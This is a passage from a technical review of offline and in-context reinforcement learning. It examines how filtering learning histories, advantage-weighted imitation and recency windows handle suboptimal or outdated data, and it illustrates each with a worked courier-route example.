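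A return-conditioned model also receives a reward after each action, so a change in rewards eventually appears in its input, whereas the agents in *Experience Rot* saw the same confirmation whether or not their call had worked. Their failure rates may therefore overstate how often agents would fail when rewards reveal the change, although a model must also have learned to respond to such evidence.

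It is also unclear whether agents copy old actions because those actions succeeded. Xu and colleagues kept only successful earlier tasks, so they couldn't compare the influence of successes and failures. A general tendency to repeat text from the context would produce similar results, and the agents showed signs of it. When only the documentation specified the format, experienced agents in every run copied the way the earlier call had written the start time, although this detail had no effect on success. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents with out-of-date experience copied the check, and success rose to 88%. Agents may also skip the documentation to save effort.

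Researchers could separate these explanations by showing agents old calls that failed or had no recorded outcome. If agents copied those calls as often as successful ones, past success would not be the cause. For a return-conditioned model, researchers could choose two actions, one of which high returns had mostly followed in the old data, and swap their effects after training. They could then run the model with low and high target returns. If it chose the previously high-return action more often as the target rose, the target would be contributing to the obsolete behaviour.

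## Filtering learning histories by improvement and stability

The simplest protection against copying bad behaviour is to delete it before training. For a log of separate trajectories, this means cloning only those with the highest returns. Learning histories need a different filter because the model has to learn partly from the early failures. Learning history filtering (LHF), a method from 2025, scores each history as a whole by how much and how steadily the recorded agent improved. Both filters raise scores on standard tasks, but neither checks whether the recorded behaviour would still work. LHF may also discard histories in which an agent recovers from a shift.

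### Cloning the top share

In the Decision Transformer experiments, Chen and colleagues cloned the top 10%, 25%, 40% or 100% of the recorded steps, ranked by the return of the episode they came from. Across eight simulated-robot datasets, the average scores were 56.7, 52.7, 49.4 and 39.5, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. The benefit of filtering depends on how much the data vary in quality. For a running robot, cloning the top 10% raised the score from 4.3 to 40.8 when the data covered an agent's whole training period. When a single half-trained policy produced all the data, the score barely changed (43.1 without the filter, 42.9 with it), probably because the trajectories were all of similar quality.

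With little data, the same filter can greatly reduce performance. On the Atari game Pong, cloning all of a 500,000-step sample scored 85.2, while cloning only the best tenth scored 2.5. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites this loss of data as a reason to reweight low-return trajectories instead of deleting them. The cut-off is also hard to choose. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best one requires running the resulting policies in the environment, so they use the filter to understand the Decision Transformer and don't consider it a realistic method.

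In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) tested filtered cloning with the cut-off fixed in advance at 10% and each trajectory's whole return moved to its last step. On nine D4RL datasets, filtered cloning averaged 78.2, the Decision Transformer 75.4 and plain cloning 38.7. Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. On one hopping-robot dataset, it scored lower than plain cloning, 61.1 against 64.4. On two robot-arm tasks where a trajectory either succeeds or fails, cloning only the successes reached an average success rate of 89%, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer.

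These margins are small relative to the variation between runs. Omori and colleagues suggest that the two methods perform similarly because, when the reward arrives only at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark which trajectories were good. A model conditioned on a high return should therefore behave much like one trained on the good trajectories alone.

The two methods should then also fail alike after a shift. In the log of 1,000 courier trips, both always choose the obsolete route A. Loosening the cut-off barely helps. The 720 old trips on A rank first, so every filter that keeps up to 72% of the log yields the same policy. The best cut-off keeps 95% of the log, and the resulting policy earns 2.21 per trip in the new regime, against 2.15 with no filter. Choosing the cut-off by running the policies under current conditions would at least reveal the problem, since all of them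 would earn far less than the returns in the log.

### Scoring a whole history

Algorithm Distillation learns by imitating an agent that is getting better, so keeping only the best episodes would remove the improvement it needs to learn from. But a model that imitates complete histories also picks up the source algorithm's slow progress and its mistakes. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues (not the Decision Transformer group) therefore leave each history intact and change how often it appears in the training data.

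Each history D comes from one run in one environment and gets two scores, computed from the returns of its successive episodes:

Improvement(D) = (R̄ + G) / (2 · R_max),

Stability(D) = 1 + d̄ / R_max.

R̄ is the mean return over the history's episodes, G is the gap between its highest and lowest episode returns, and R_max is the highest return available in that environment. d̄ is the average of the negative changes in return from one episode to the next. If an agent's returns are 2, 5, 4, 8 and 5, the negative changes are −1 and −3, so d̄ is −2. With an R_max of 10, its stability is 0.8. Its mean is 4.8 and its gap is 6, so its improvement is 0.54. Both scores lie between 0 and 1 as long as returns lie between 0 and R_max.

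A weighted sum combines them:

U(D) = Improvement(D) + λ · Stability(D),

where λ sets the importance of stability. Chen and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main experiments.

Despite its name, the improvement score doesn't depend on the order of the episodes. An agent that goes from 2 to 10 and one that goes from 10 to 2 have the same mean and the same gap. Only the stability score differs between them, and it averages the drops instead of adding them up, so a long gradual decline lowers it only slightly. The returns 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 get 0.7 for improvement and 0.8 for stability, a total of 1.5. The same returns in rising order get 1.7.

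### From scores to a new dataset

LHF then turns the scores into probabilities. Within each environment, a history's probability of selection is

P(D) = (U(D) − U_min) / (U_max − U_min),

where U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest totals among that environment's histories. The best history thus has probability 1 and the worst has probability 0, however small the difference between them. The new dataset comes from repeated passes:

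1. Go through the environment's histories one by one, and for each draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Add a copy of the history to the new dataset if the number is no higher than P(D).
3. Start again from the first history whenever a pass ends, and stop as soon as the new dataset has as many histories as the old one.

If the average probability is 0.5, filling the dataset takes about two passes, so the best history appears twice, an average one about once and the worst not at all. Training then proceeds as usual. The dataset stays the same size, so a gain can't come from training on more or less data, and no environment drops out. But because some histories are repeated, the model trains on fewer distinct ones.

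On average, selecting a history with probability P has the same effect as multiplying its training loss by P. Chen and colleagues took the idea from work on weighted training, where giving more weight to less noisy examples can provably improve predictions in some classification and regression problems. They leave an equivalent proof for agents that learn in context as an open question, so the case for LHF rests on experiments.

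### Gains on grids and robot arms

The training histories came from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For every environment, Chen and colleagues ran 100 PPO agents and saved one history from each. The tasks were of two kinds:

- Four grid tasks based on Dark Room. Darkroom is the original 9 × 9 version, with 73 goal positions for training and the other 8 for testing. Darkroom-Large has a 15 × 15 grid. Dark Key-to-Door adds a key that the agent must find before the door. Darkroom-Permuted fixes the goal but shuffles the effects of the five actions, which gives 120 tasks, 12 of them reserved for testing.
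- Eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as reaching a point or unlocking a door, with new goal positions at test time.

The filter was applied to the training data for three base methods: Algorithm Distillation (AD), the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) and Distillation for In-Context Planning (DICP). DICP also learns to predict rewards and next states, which lets it simulate several courses of action before choosing one. DPT was used only in the grid tasks because it needs optimal actions for training, and these are unavailable for the robot arm.

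Chen and colleagues measure the gain as the relative increase in mean return over all test episodes when the filter is used. Because the mean covers the whole test, it reflects fast learning as well as good final performance. The next table shows the gains on the grid tasks, in per cent. In the noisy condition, agents that acted at random replaced 30% of the PPO agents.

| Task | AD | AD, noisy | DICP | DICP, noisy | DPT | DPT, noisy |
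|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom | 25.1 | 90.7 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Darkroom-Permuted | 5.0 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Darkroom-Large | 3.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 13.9 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| Average | 8.8 | 27.8 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more when the data are noisy. The gain rose with noise in nine of the twelve pairs, as expected when a quality filter has more bad data to remove. But most of the increase in AD's mean gain comes from Darkroom. On the other three tasks, it rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%, and DPT gained less with noisy data than with clean data on two tasks. The percentages compare two models trained on the same noisy data, one of them with filtering, so a gain of 90.7% doesn't mean the filtered model performed as well as one trained on clean histories.

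The robot-arm tasks produced the largest gain, and also the first losses.

| Task | DICP | AD |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-Wall | 141.3 | 5.9 |
| Door-Unlock | 77.8 | 4.8 |
| Reach | 64.6 | 2.4 |
| Basketball | 51.2 | 7.7 |
| Push | 18.9 | −0.4 |
| Soccer | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| Button-Press | 2.4 | 13.4 |
| Hand-Insert | −0.8 | 43.5 |
| Average | 46.2 | 11.7 |

The gains vary so much between tasks that few are close to the average. AD's average of 11.7% depends heavily on its gain in Hand-Insert, and half its gains are below 6%. A gain above 100%, such as DICP's in Reach-Wall, is hard to interpret without the baseline, because a small absolute change is a large percentage gain when the unfiltered model scores very low.

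### Shorter histories, smaller models and other settings

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter with only the first half of every history, which leaves out the period when the PPO agents had learned most. The filter's average gains on the grid tasks were 11.2% for AD, 4.9% for DICP and 8.3% for DPT. In Dark Key-to-Door the gains were only 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.1%, and in Darkroom-Permuted the filter lowered DPT's return by 2.8%. With four of the model's dimensions halved, including the numbers of layers and attention heads, the average gains were 12.6%, 13.0% and 4.2%, and the filter again slightly lowered DPT's return in Darkroom-Permuted.

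The choice of source algorithm had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues replaced PPO with Soft Actor-Critic, another common algorithm, on four of the robot-arm tasks. AD's average gain on those tasks rose from 8% with PPO's histories to 44% with the new ones, while DICP's fell from 25% to 9%. In Reach, AD's gain rose from 2.4% to 110.4%. So the benefit doesn't depend on PPO, but its size with one source algorithm can't be inferred from its size with the other.

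Each figure is the average of three runs, which is too few for a gain of one or two per cent to mean much. The consistency of the gains across experiments is better evidence. The six sets of results contain 72 comparisons, of which 66 show a gain, one shows no change and five show a loss of at most 2.8%. Thirteen of the gains are below 3%. The comparisons are not independent, but a filter with no real effect would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided count.

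In Darkroom, Chen and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on stability, for AD and DICP. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 did better than 0, where stability has no effect, and 1,000, where the score depends almost entirely on stability. Even the worst setting roughly matched the unfiltered baseline. They also tried another formula for the selection probabilities, which exaggerates differences between scores by an adjustable amount. It too beat the baseline or came close to it.

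### Every lifetime has one task

None of these experiments changes the task during a lifetime. Each training history comes from a single environment with fixed rewards and dynamics. At test time, the model starts with an empty context in an environment it has never seen and stays there until the last episode, so all the evidence in its context is current.

Darkroom-Permuted comes closest to a shift, because the actions have different effects in different tasks. Action 1 may move the agent up in one training task and left in another, so the model has to discover what each action does in each new task. But the mapping stays fixed throughout the test, so what the agent learns there doesn't go out of date. The gains on this task were among the smaller ones, between 2.6% and 9.2% with clean data.

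The results therefore support only the claim that, when conditions stay the same, training on high-scoring histories usually gives an agent that learns faster or performs better in the end. They provide no evidence on whether that agent would abandon a previously successful behaviour after conditions change. Testing this would also require a different measure, because a mean over all test episodes can hide an agent's failure to recover.

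### A history that recovers from a shift

Suppose someone included shifts in the training data, as Run and Ding recommend, and then applied LHF with its usual settings. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the following is an inference from their formulas, using invented returns. The highest possible return is 10 and λ is 1. One agent learns steadily under constant conditions. The other two learn and then experience a shift after their third episode. One of them learns again, and the other never recovers.

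| History | Episode returns | Improvement | Stability | Total | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady learning | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Learning, shift, recovery | 2, 6, 10, 2, 6, 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Learning, shift, no recovery | 2, 6, 10, 2, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second agent gives up a behaviour that used to earn 10 and finds a new one, which is what a model should learn to do after a shift. But the filter selects its history in only one pass out of nine. In a large pool with equal numbers of the three kinds, recoveries would fall from a third of the training data to a tenth, and the rest would show steady learning under constant conditions.

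The low score comes entirely from the drop between the third and fourth episodes, which the shift caused and the agent could not have avoided. The formula treats that drop like a lapse by the learner. Other histories get higher totals even though a model could learn nothing about adaptation from them. The steady decline from 10 to 2 has a total of 1.5, so the filter would select it seven times as often as the recovery. An agent that acts at random and alternates between returns of 0 and 1 has a total of 0.975, also above the recovering agent's 0.9. Chen and colleagues added similar random agents to the data in their noise test because a good filter should remove them.

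The result depends strongly on λ. At λ = 0, the recovery and the steady history both score 0.7, so the filter always selects both. The recovery's probability of selection falls to 0.2 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.06 at λ = 2. In Darkroom, however, a moderate λ worked better than λ = 0. Someone who tuned λ on tasks without shifts would therefore move away from λ = 0, the only setting that keeps every recovery in this example.

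The shift may also lower the best available return. If the maximum falls from 10 to 6, an agent that relearns perfectly might have returns of 2, 6, 10, 2, 4 and 6. Because the formula uses one R_max for the whole environment, all of these returns are measured against 10. The agent's total is 0.85, and its final episode scores as mediocre even though it was perfect.

### What the method's defenders could reply

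The example probably exaggerates the size of the effect because it has only six episodes. Darkroom histories run to about 50 episodes, and ordinary learning is uneven, so a history contains many drops with or without a shift. An agent with 20 drops of 1 point each has a stability of 0.90. Adding one drop of 8 for a shift lowers it only to 0.87, because the average now covers 21 drops. The recovering agent would lose a little more through the lower returns while it relearns, but it could still rank well in the pool. A single shift lowers stability more when learning is smoother. The example is right about the direction of the effect, since a drop larger than a history's average drop always lowers its stability.

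Another reply is that LHF compares histories only within one environment, so the example is wrong to mix histories with and without shifts. If every agent in the pool went through the same shift, every history would contain the drop. With only the last two rows of the table in the pool, the recovery has the higher total, so its selection probability is 1 and the probability for the failure to recover is 0. This defence works if all the agents did about equally well before the shift. But an agent that never learned anything has no gains to lose when conditions change. If it earns 2 in every episode, its total is 1.1, and adding it to the pool cuts the recovery's probability from 1 to 0.33.

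In the published experiments, LHF also discarded no lessons about shifts, because the data contained none. Some PPO histories probably included a collapse followed by a recovery, because training can be unstable. But the right response to a collapse under constant conditions is to return to what worked before, which after a shift would mean imitating obsolete behaviour. Removing such histories could even help a model that will later face changing conditions, although no experiment has tested this.

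LHF is a reasonable filter for the problem it was built for, but applying it unchanged to data with shifts is risky. Run and Ding, who mention LHF in their survey, make the general point that a filter for changing environments should remove low-return episodes but also keep the transitions that show when old context stopped being valid. In the example, those transitions are in the episodes around the drop, which lower the stability score.

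A small change to the scoring would partly achieve this. One could cut each history at the shift, score each part against the best return of its own regime, average the two scores, and then keep or drop the whole history. Both parts of the recovering history (2, 6, 10 and again 2, 6, 10) then score 1.7, the same as steady learning. If the best return after the shift is still 10, the part without recovery (2, 2, 2) scores 1.1, which lowers that history's average to 1.4. The filter would always select the steady and recovering histories and never the one without recovery. It would also keep the old and new evidence together in one sequence, which the model needs to learn when to stop relying on the old part. But whoever prepares the data would have to know when each shift happened, and the episode returns alone are not always enough to identify it, because an agent's returns can also collapse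 while its environment stays the same.

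## Learning from suboptimal data by weighting better actions

A mediocre trajectory can contain good decisions. A rider who takes two wrong turns may still choose the right road at the last junction, but a filter on whole trajectories must keep or drop all three choices together. Advantage weighting keeps every trajectory and gives its better actions more influence on training. Dong and colleagues used this idea in the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT). When trained on poor data, DIT often did about as well as a model trained on optimal actions. But the weights come from recorded rewards, so after a shift they can favour an action that no longer works well.

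### Advantage and its use as a weight

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected future reward if the policy also chooses the action in s. Under the courier firm's original pay scheme, a trip by the river road earned 9 euros and a trip by the ring road earned 6. A rider who takes the river road on a fifth of trips earns 6.6 euros per trip on average, so the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is +2.4 for the river road and −0.6 for the ring road.

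Weighted imitation multiplies the training loss for each recorded action by exp(A/η), where η is a positive number that the designer chooses. With η = 1, each river trip gets a weight of 11.0 and each ring trip 0.55. A model that fits the weighted log takes the river road 83% of the time instead of 20%. With η = 3, it takes the river road only 40% of the time, and as η grows, the result approaches plain behaviour cloning. An action that never occurs in the log gets no weight, however good it is.

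The method is older than its use in agents that adapt through context. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to two steps of ordinary supervised learning, one to predict values and one to predict actions, with better actions weighted more heavily. It calculated advantages from the returns that followed each action, and a later variant replaced those returns with a learned Q-function to reduce noise (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

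### How the Decision Importance Transformer works

DIT uses the architecture of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) but has no optimal actions to learn from. Its data consist of trajectories from many tasks, and nothing in the data identifies the task behind each trajectory. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a recorded trajectory Dⁱ and use each of its states as a query.
2. Use the action recorded in that state as a stand-in for the missing optimal label.
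3. Estimate the action's advantage from the earlier part of the trajectory.
4. Turn the estimate into a weight, and train the policy to predict the action with that weight.

The third step is the hardest because a single trajectory may be all the evidence about its task, whereas with a known task one could average over many trajectories. Dong and colleagues therefore train two additional transformers on all the trajectories together, one to estimate Q and one to estimate V. Both take as input the history before step h, including the return Gⱼ for each earlier step j, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimates and the actual return at step h, plus a term that penalizes inconsistency between the estimates for successive steps. The estimated advantage is Â = Q̂ − V̂.

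By this definition, Gⱼ also includes rewards that arrived after step h, so the estimators score each action partly with hindsight. They can do this because they only score finished recordings, but good or bad luck in a single trajectory may affect the estimate.

The policy transformer T then minimises

L(θ) = −(1/mH) · Σᵢ Σₕ wₕⁱ · log T(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ, Dⁱ; θ), with wₕⁱ = exp(Â(sₕⁱ, aₕⁱ)/η),

where m is the number of trajectories and H their length. Dong and colleagues set η to 1 in all their experiments. Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the two value estimators. It acts like DPT, from an existing set of interactions or from experience that it gathers itself.

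Dong and colleagues show that, if the advantages are exact, the ideal policy under exponential weighting is proportional to π_b(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/η) in each situation, where π_b is the policy that produced the data. This policy maximises the average advantage minus η times its divergence from π_b. A large η suits good data, and a small one lets the model depart further from bad data. They also prove that, on the tasks that produced the data, the weighted policy achieves a higher return than π_b when the advantages are small enough.

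### How poor the data were, and how well it worked

The tests covered one family of slot-machine problems and four sequential tasks.

| Task | Source of the training data | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 20 slot-machine arms with related payouts | Randomly generated policies, many with a strong preference for one random arm | 100,000 training datasets |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 grid | Mixture of optimal and random actions | 80 goals for training, 20 for testing |
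| Miniworld, finding a box of the right colour from camera images | Mixture of optimal and random actions | 4 box colours |
| Meta-World, moving a robot hand to a target | Practice runs of Soft Actor-Critic | 15 for training, 5 for testing |
| Half-Cheetah, running at a target speed | Practice runs of Soft Actor-Critic | 35 for training, 5 for testing |

In Dark Room and Miniworld, Dong and colleagues chose the share of optimal actions so that the average reward stayed below 30% of the optimum. The two robot datasets came from agents that had trained until they stopped improving, so the data could include good behaviour as well as early failures.

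Two of the comparison methods had more information than DIT. DPT used the same contexts but also received optimal actions for its query states, and Algorithm Distillation received complete learning histories. Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that takes a short example trajectory as a prompt, used the same data as DIT. The comparison also included a behaviour-cloning version of DIT without the weights, to measure the effect of the weighting. Soft Actor-Critic learned each test task from scratch.

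Dong and colleagues present the scores as graphs, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the exact differences. On the slot machines, DIT did about as well as standard algorithms designed for such problems and slightly worse than DPT. In Dark Room, it began below DPT and Algorithm Distillation but overtook both within 40 episodes of collecting its own experience. The unweighted version did poorly, and Soft Actor-Critic improved little in that time. On the robot tasks, DIT did better than Prompt-DT, the unweighted version and Algorithm Distillation, but worse than DPT. The gap between DIT and DPT was larger on Meta-World, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the greater difficulty of that task and to DPT's labels for states outside the recorded trajectories.

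In Miniworld, Dong and colleagues also compared DIT with a version of DPT that was given optimal labels only for states in the recorded trajectories. They expected this version to be an upper bound for DIT, against which they could measure how much of the available benefit the weighting captures. When the agents started with an empty context, however, DPT struggled while DIT gradually improved. This result favours DIT, but it also means that this version of DPT was not an upper bound, so the comparison can't show how close DIT came to the limit.

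Dong and colleagues say that the method also requires recorded policies that earn reasonable rewards, and that a model is highly unlikely to infer near-optimal actions from purely random trajectories.

### Other ways to learn from poor behaviour

An earlier method generates data that show the gradual improvement missing from poor data. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) run an existing policy in the environment and replace some of its actions with random ones. The probability of a random action starts at 1 and falls slightly after every step, so the recording resembles an agent's learning history. They then use Algorithm Distillation to train a model on these recordings, so they don't have to train an agent on every task.

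Zisman and colleagues simulated imperfect demonstrators by no longer reducing the noise before it reached zero. The agents trained on this data clearly outperformed the best behaviour in it.

| Task | Demonstrator's level, relative to optimal | Demonstrator's return | Trained agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 40% | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 50% | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze, a 3D search for a hidden platform | 50% | 0.52 | 0.92 |

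The gains shrank as the demonstrators got worse. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent trained on data at 30% of the optimum still outperformed its demonstrator but had trouble finding the door. At 15%, the agent learned only to collect the key, probably because the recordings contained too few examples of reaching the door. Spreading the artificial improvement over 2,000 episodes per goal worked best, while 200 and 10,000 episodes both gave smaller gains.

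*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces imitation with a transformer that estimates the value of every action from the context and picks the action with the highest estimate. The paper compares it with a transformer that predicts the recorded actions, in a task with ten slot-machine arms and 200 rounds. The scores are total shortfalls from the best arm, so lower is better.

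| Share of expert trajectories in the data | Learning values | Predicting recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The value learner did well even with purely random data, which Dong and colleagues consider insufficient for their method. Riders who choose at random are bad examples, but they try every road, and their payments show which one is best. Weighted imitation uses those payments only to adjust how often it copies each action.

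A model that learns values may overrate actions it has never seen taken. When three of the ten arms were missing from a task's records, Lin and colleagues' model chose a missing arm and did worse as a result in about 21% of tasks. In Dark Room, its results with random data also varied greatly between training runs, with a mean of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 8.8. Weighted imitation is less prone to overrating unseen actions because it stays close to the recorded behaviour.

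### Poor data still point to the right action

Like the noisy-data tests of history filtering, these experiments show that a model can learn good behaviour from bad examples as long as the rewards in the data still apply. However, researchers usually make bad examples by mixing optimal actions with uniformly random ones, which gives the model a strong hint. The random part adds equally to all actions, so the optimal action remains the most common one in every situation. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), which trains agents from preferences between trajectories, likewise mixes optimal and random behaviour in Dark Room and uses half-trained agents as poor demonstrators on a robot arm.

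In outdated data, the wrong action can be both the most common and the best rewarded. Recorded rewards can be used to identify an action that was poor when the agent took it, but not one that was good then and is poor now. In the log of 1,000 courier trips, route A returned 10 and route B returned 2 in the old regime, while in the new one A returns 1 and B returns 6. The advantage of each route therefore depends on which trips are included in the averages.

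| Trips used | Mean return of A | Mean return of B | Average over all riders | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 9.42 | 2.87 | 7.91 | +1.51 | −5.04 |
| New regime only | 1 | 6 | 3.50 | −2.50 | +2.50 |

With the pooled estimates and η = 1, the weights raise the share of A from 77% to more than 99.9%. The agent then earns about 1.00 per trip in the new regime, compared with 2.15 for behaviour cloning. Dividing all returns by 10 first makes the weighting more cautious, but A's share still rises to 87% and earnings still fall to 1.67. In both cases the weighting improves the average return under the pooled conditions, as expected from the theory.

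New data correct the pooled estimate slowly. If riders in the new regime keep splitting evenly between the routes, the mean for B overtakes the mean for A only after 1,600 new trips, even though one trip on each route would be enough to reveal the new payments.

Noise distillation would fail differently. Suppose the demonstrator still takes the river road after the pay scheme has changed, when that road earns 3 euros and the ring road 8. Random choices between the two earn 5.5 on average, so as the noise fades, earnings would fall from 5.5 to 3 instead of rising as intended. If the firm made the recording before the change, earnings would rise, but the choices would converge on the route that is now obsolete.

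### What weighting would need after a shift

Advantage weighting helps after a shift if the advantages describe the current regime and the log contains the action that is now better. Suppose the designer knows the current returns and applies them to all 1,000 recorded choices. The average return is 2.15, so A's advantage is −1.15 and B's is +3.85. With η = 1, A's share falls from 77% to 2%, and the agent earns 5.89 of a possible 6. The 180 old trips on B become useful, although a quality filter would have discarded them as the worst of the old behaviour.

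DIT might be able to make this distinction without labels, because it estimates advantages from the history of each trajectory. The pooled calculation applies directly to DIT only because each trajectory in the courier log is a single trip, with no history to reveal the regime. If each trajectory contained 20 trips under one pay scheme, the earlier payments would show which scheme applied, and the estimators could learn that A is worth 1 after a history of new payments and 10 after a history of old ones. DIT would then treat the two regimes as two tasks. Lin and colleagues similarly note that when hidden tasks look alike but reward opposite actions, rewards from the current attempt can show which task is active, while pooled histories without labels can't.

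Even with correct weights, the policy would still depend on its context when it acts. When Dong and colleagues gave DIT trajectories from the wrong task, its performance fell sharply. That context held no valid evidence the agent could have used instead, so the experiment doesn't test stale imitation. Lin and colleagues came closer in a small task with a hidden goal. With only two observations from the current task, their model chose the best action 88% of the time. Adding 24 observations from unrelated tasks lowered this to 87%, and adding 24 from the same task raised it to 96%. A model can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant experience, though this one was trained with irrelevant observations as a standard part of its input, and the goal never moved.

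As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of advantage weighting across a shift within an agent's lifetime, although the literature on changing environments is large and one may have been missed. Lin and colleagues report results for a "non-stationary" environment, but their test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, and each task stays fixed while the agent works on it. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (2024) trains agents on recorded data from simulated robots, then changes gravity, joint damping or body mass every 50 steps during a run. Its experiments concern how well the agent identifies the new dynamics, so they don't show what advantage weighting would add.

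DIT would be easy to test in Dark Room. Researchers could record long trajectories in which the goal moves halfway through, then train three versions of the model: one without weights, one weighted by advantages averaged over both goal positions, and one weighted by advantages estimated separately for each position. If separate estimates matter as much as the courier example suggests, the version with averaged advantages should be the slowest to leave the old goal.

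## Selecting data that still describes the current conditions

Estimating advantages separately for each regime requires working out which records belong to which regime. A validity filter attempts this by keeping or weighting data according to whether it still describes the current conditions. Logs don't record validity, so these filters estimate it from a record's age, the return that still seems possible, agreement with the environment's present dynamics, or similarity to the present situation. Several of the methods below were designed for other problems and can fail badly after a shift.

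### Windows, discounts and restarts

A fixed window keeps the last w observations and deletes the rest. With discounting, each new observation multiplies the weight of every older one by a factor γ below 1, so old evidence fades. Run and Ding trace these rules to earlier work on slot-machine problems with changing payouts. Both rules are based on the assumption that recent data is more likely to be valid.

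The size of the window trades delay against noise. Suppose the river road earns a courier 9 euros a trip on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the rider knows that the ring road earns 6. The rider averages the last w river trips and leaves the river road if the average falls below 6. The firm then cuts the river road's average to 3. If earnings follow a bell curve, the window has these effects:

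| River trips in the window | Chance of a misleading average before the cut | New trips until the expected average is 6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 16 | 0.003% | 8 |

Discounting with γ = 0.8 is as noisy as the nine-trip window but adapts slightly faster, since the expected average drops below 6 after four new trips. But old trips never disappear completely, and after ten new trips they still have 11% of the weight.

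An agent that uses restarts keeps its whole history until a test detects a change, then deletes it and begins again. The rider could compare the average of the last four river trips with the long-run average and restart if it is at least 4.5 euros lower. In stable conditions, about 0.1% of checks give a false alarm. After the cut, the expected gap reaches 4.5 euros on the third trip. Until a restart, the rider has the accuracy of the full record. MASTER, the algorithm behind the dynamic-regret theorem, also works by restarting.

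A false alarm in change detection deletes a large amount of valid data, and a slow decline produces no sudden gap to detect. Run and Ding therefore recommend detection and forgetting for abrupt changes and smoothing for gradual ones.

A Decision Transformer conditions on only the K most recent steps, but this recency window applies only to its context. Applying a recency filter to the weights means retraining the model on recent data.

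### When the old regime comes back

Selecting only the most recent data can fail when regimes alternate. In regime 0, the river road pays 9 euros and the ring road pays 6. In regime 1, the river road pays 3 and the ring road pays 8. Suppose payments have no noise and the firm runs regime 0 for 50 trips, regime 1 for 50, and then regime 0 again. A rider who remembers only the last ten trips switches to the ring road after the first change and soon has no record of the river road.

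When regime 0 returns, the ring road's payment falls from 8 to 6. A rider who still had early records of both roads could recognise the old scheme from that single payment and switch back on the next trip. The rider with the short memory has to rediscover the river road by trying it, and loses 3 euros on every trip until then. This is over-forgetting, which both restarts and windows cause.

A long old record can delay adaptation, so keeping everything in the context isn't a good alternative. Run and Ding suggest that the agent isolate old evidence by moving it out of the active context into a store for its regime, then bring it back when that regime returns. This depends on recognising regimes correctly, since good evidence with the wrong label goes into the wrong store.

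### Shortening the history when a better return seems possible

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) describes a model that chooses the length of its history by expected performance. It is designed to combine good parts of different trajectories, which an ordinary Decision Transformer does poorly. Suppose two recorded trajectories pass through the same junction, one that starts and ends badly and one that starts and ends well. An agent that has made the bad start will tend to predict the bad ending, because that is how the matching record continued. If it looks only at the junction, both endings fit and it can choose the good one.

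At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes its last 1, 3, 5 and so on steps, up to a maximum, as candidate histories.
2. For each candidate, it estimates the highest return-to-go that recorded trajectories with such a history achieved.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.
4. It shifts its predicted returns towards high values and predicts an action to match.

The estimate comes from expectile regression, which here uses a squared-error loss that penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. If half the matching records had a future return of 10 and half had a future return of 1, ordinary regression would predict 5.5, while this loss would give 9.9.

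On six D4RL datasets, the method averaged 63.4, against 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method. The largest gains came from datasets of an agent's practice runs, where the hopping robot's score rose from 61.9 to 89.0. Wu and colleagues also tested their model with fixed history lengths. Its total score across eight datasets was 484 with 5 steps, 508 with 20 steps and 570 with a variable length.

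Later variants of the Decision Transformer pursue high returns in other ways. Reinformer (2024) aims for the highest return in the data, and QT (2024) adds value estimates to the training. *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both after training on practice data from a walking robot. QT scored 85.1, Reinformer 68.2 and the plain Decision Transformer 68.5. The Elastic Decision Transformer scored 74.8 on this kind of data in earlier tests, but the plain version scored only 43.3 in those tests, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

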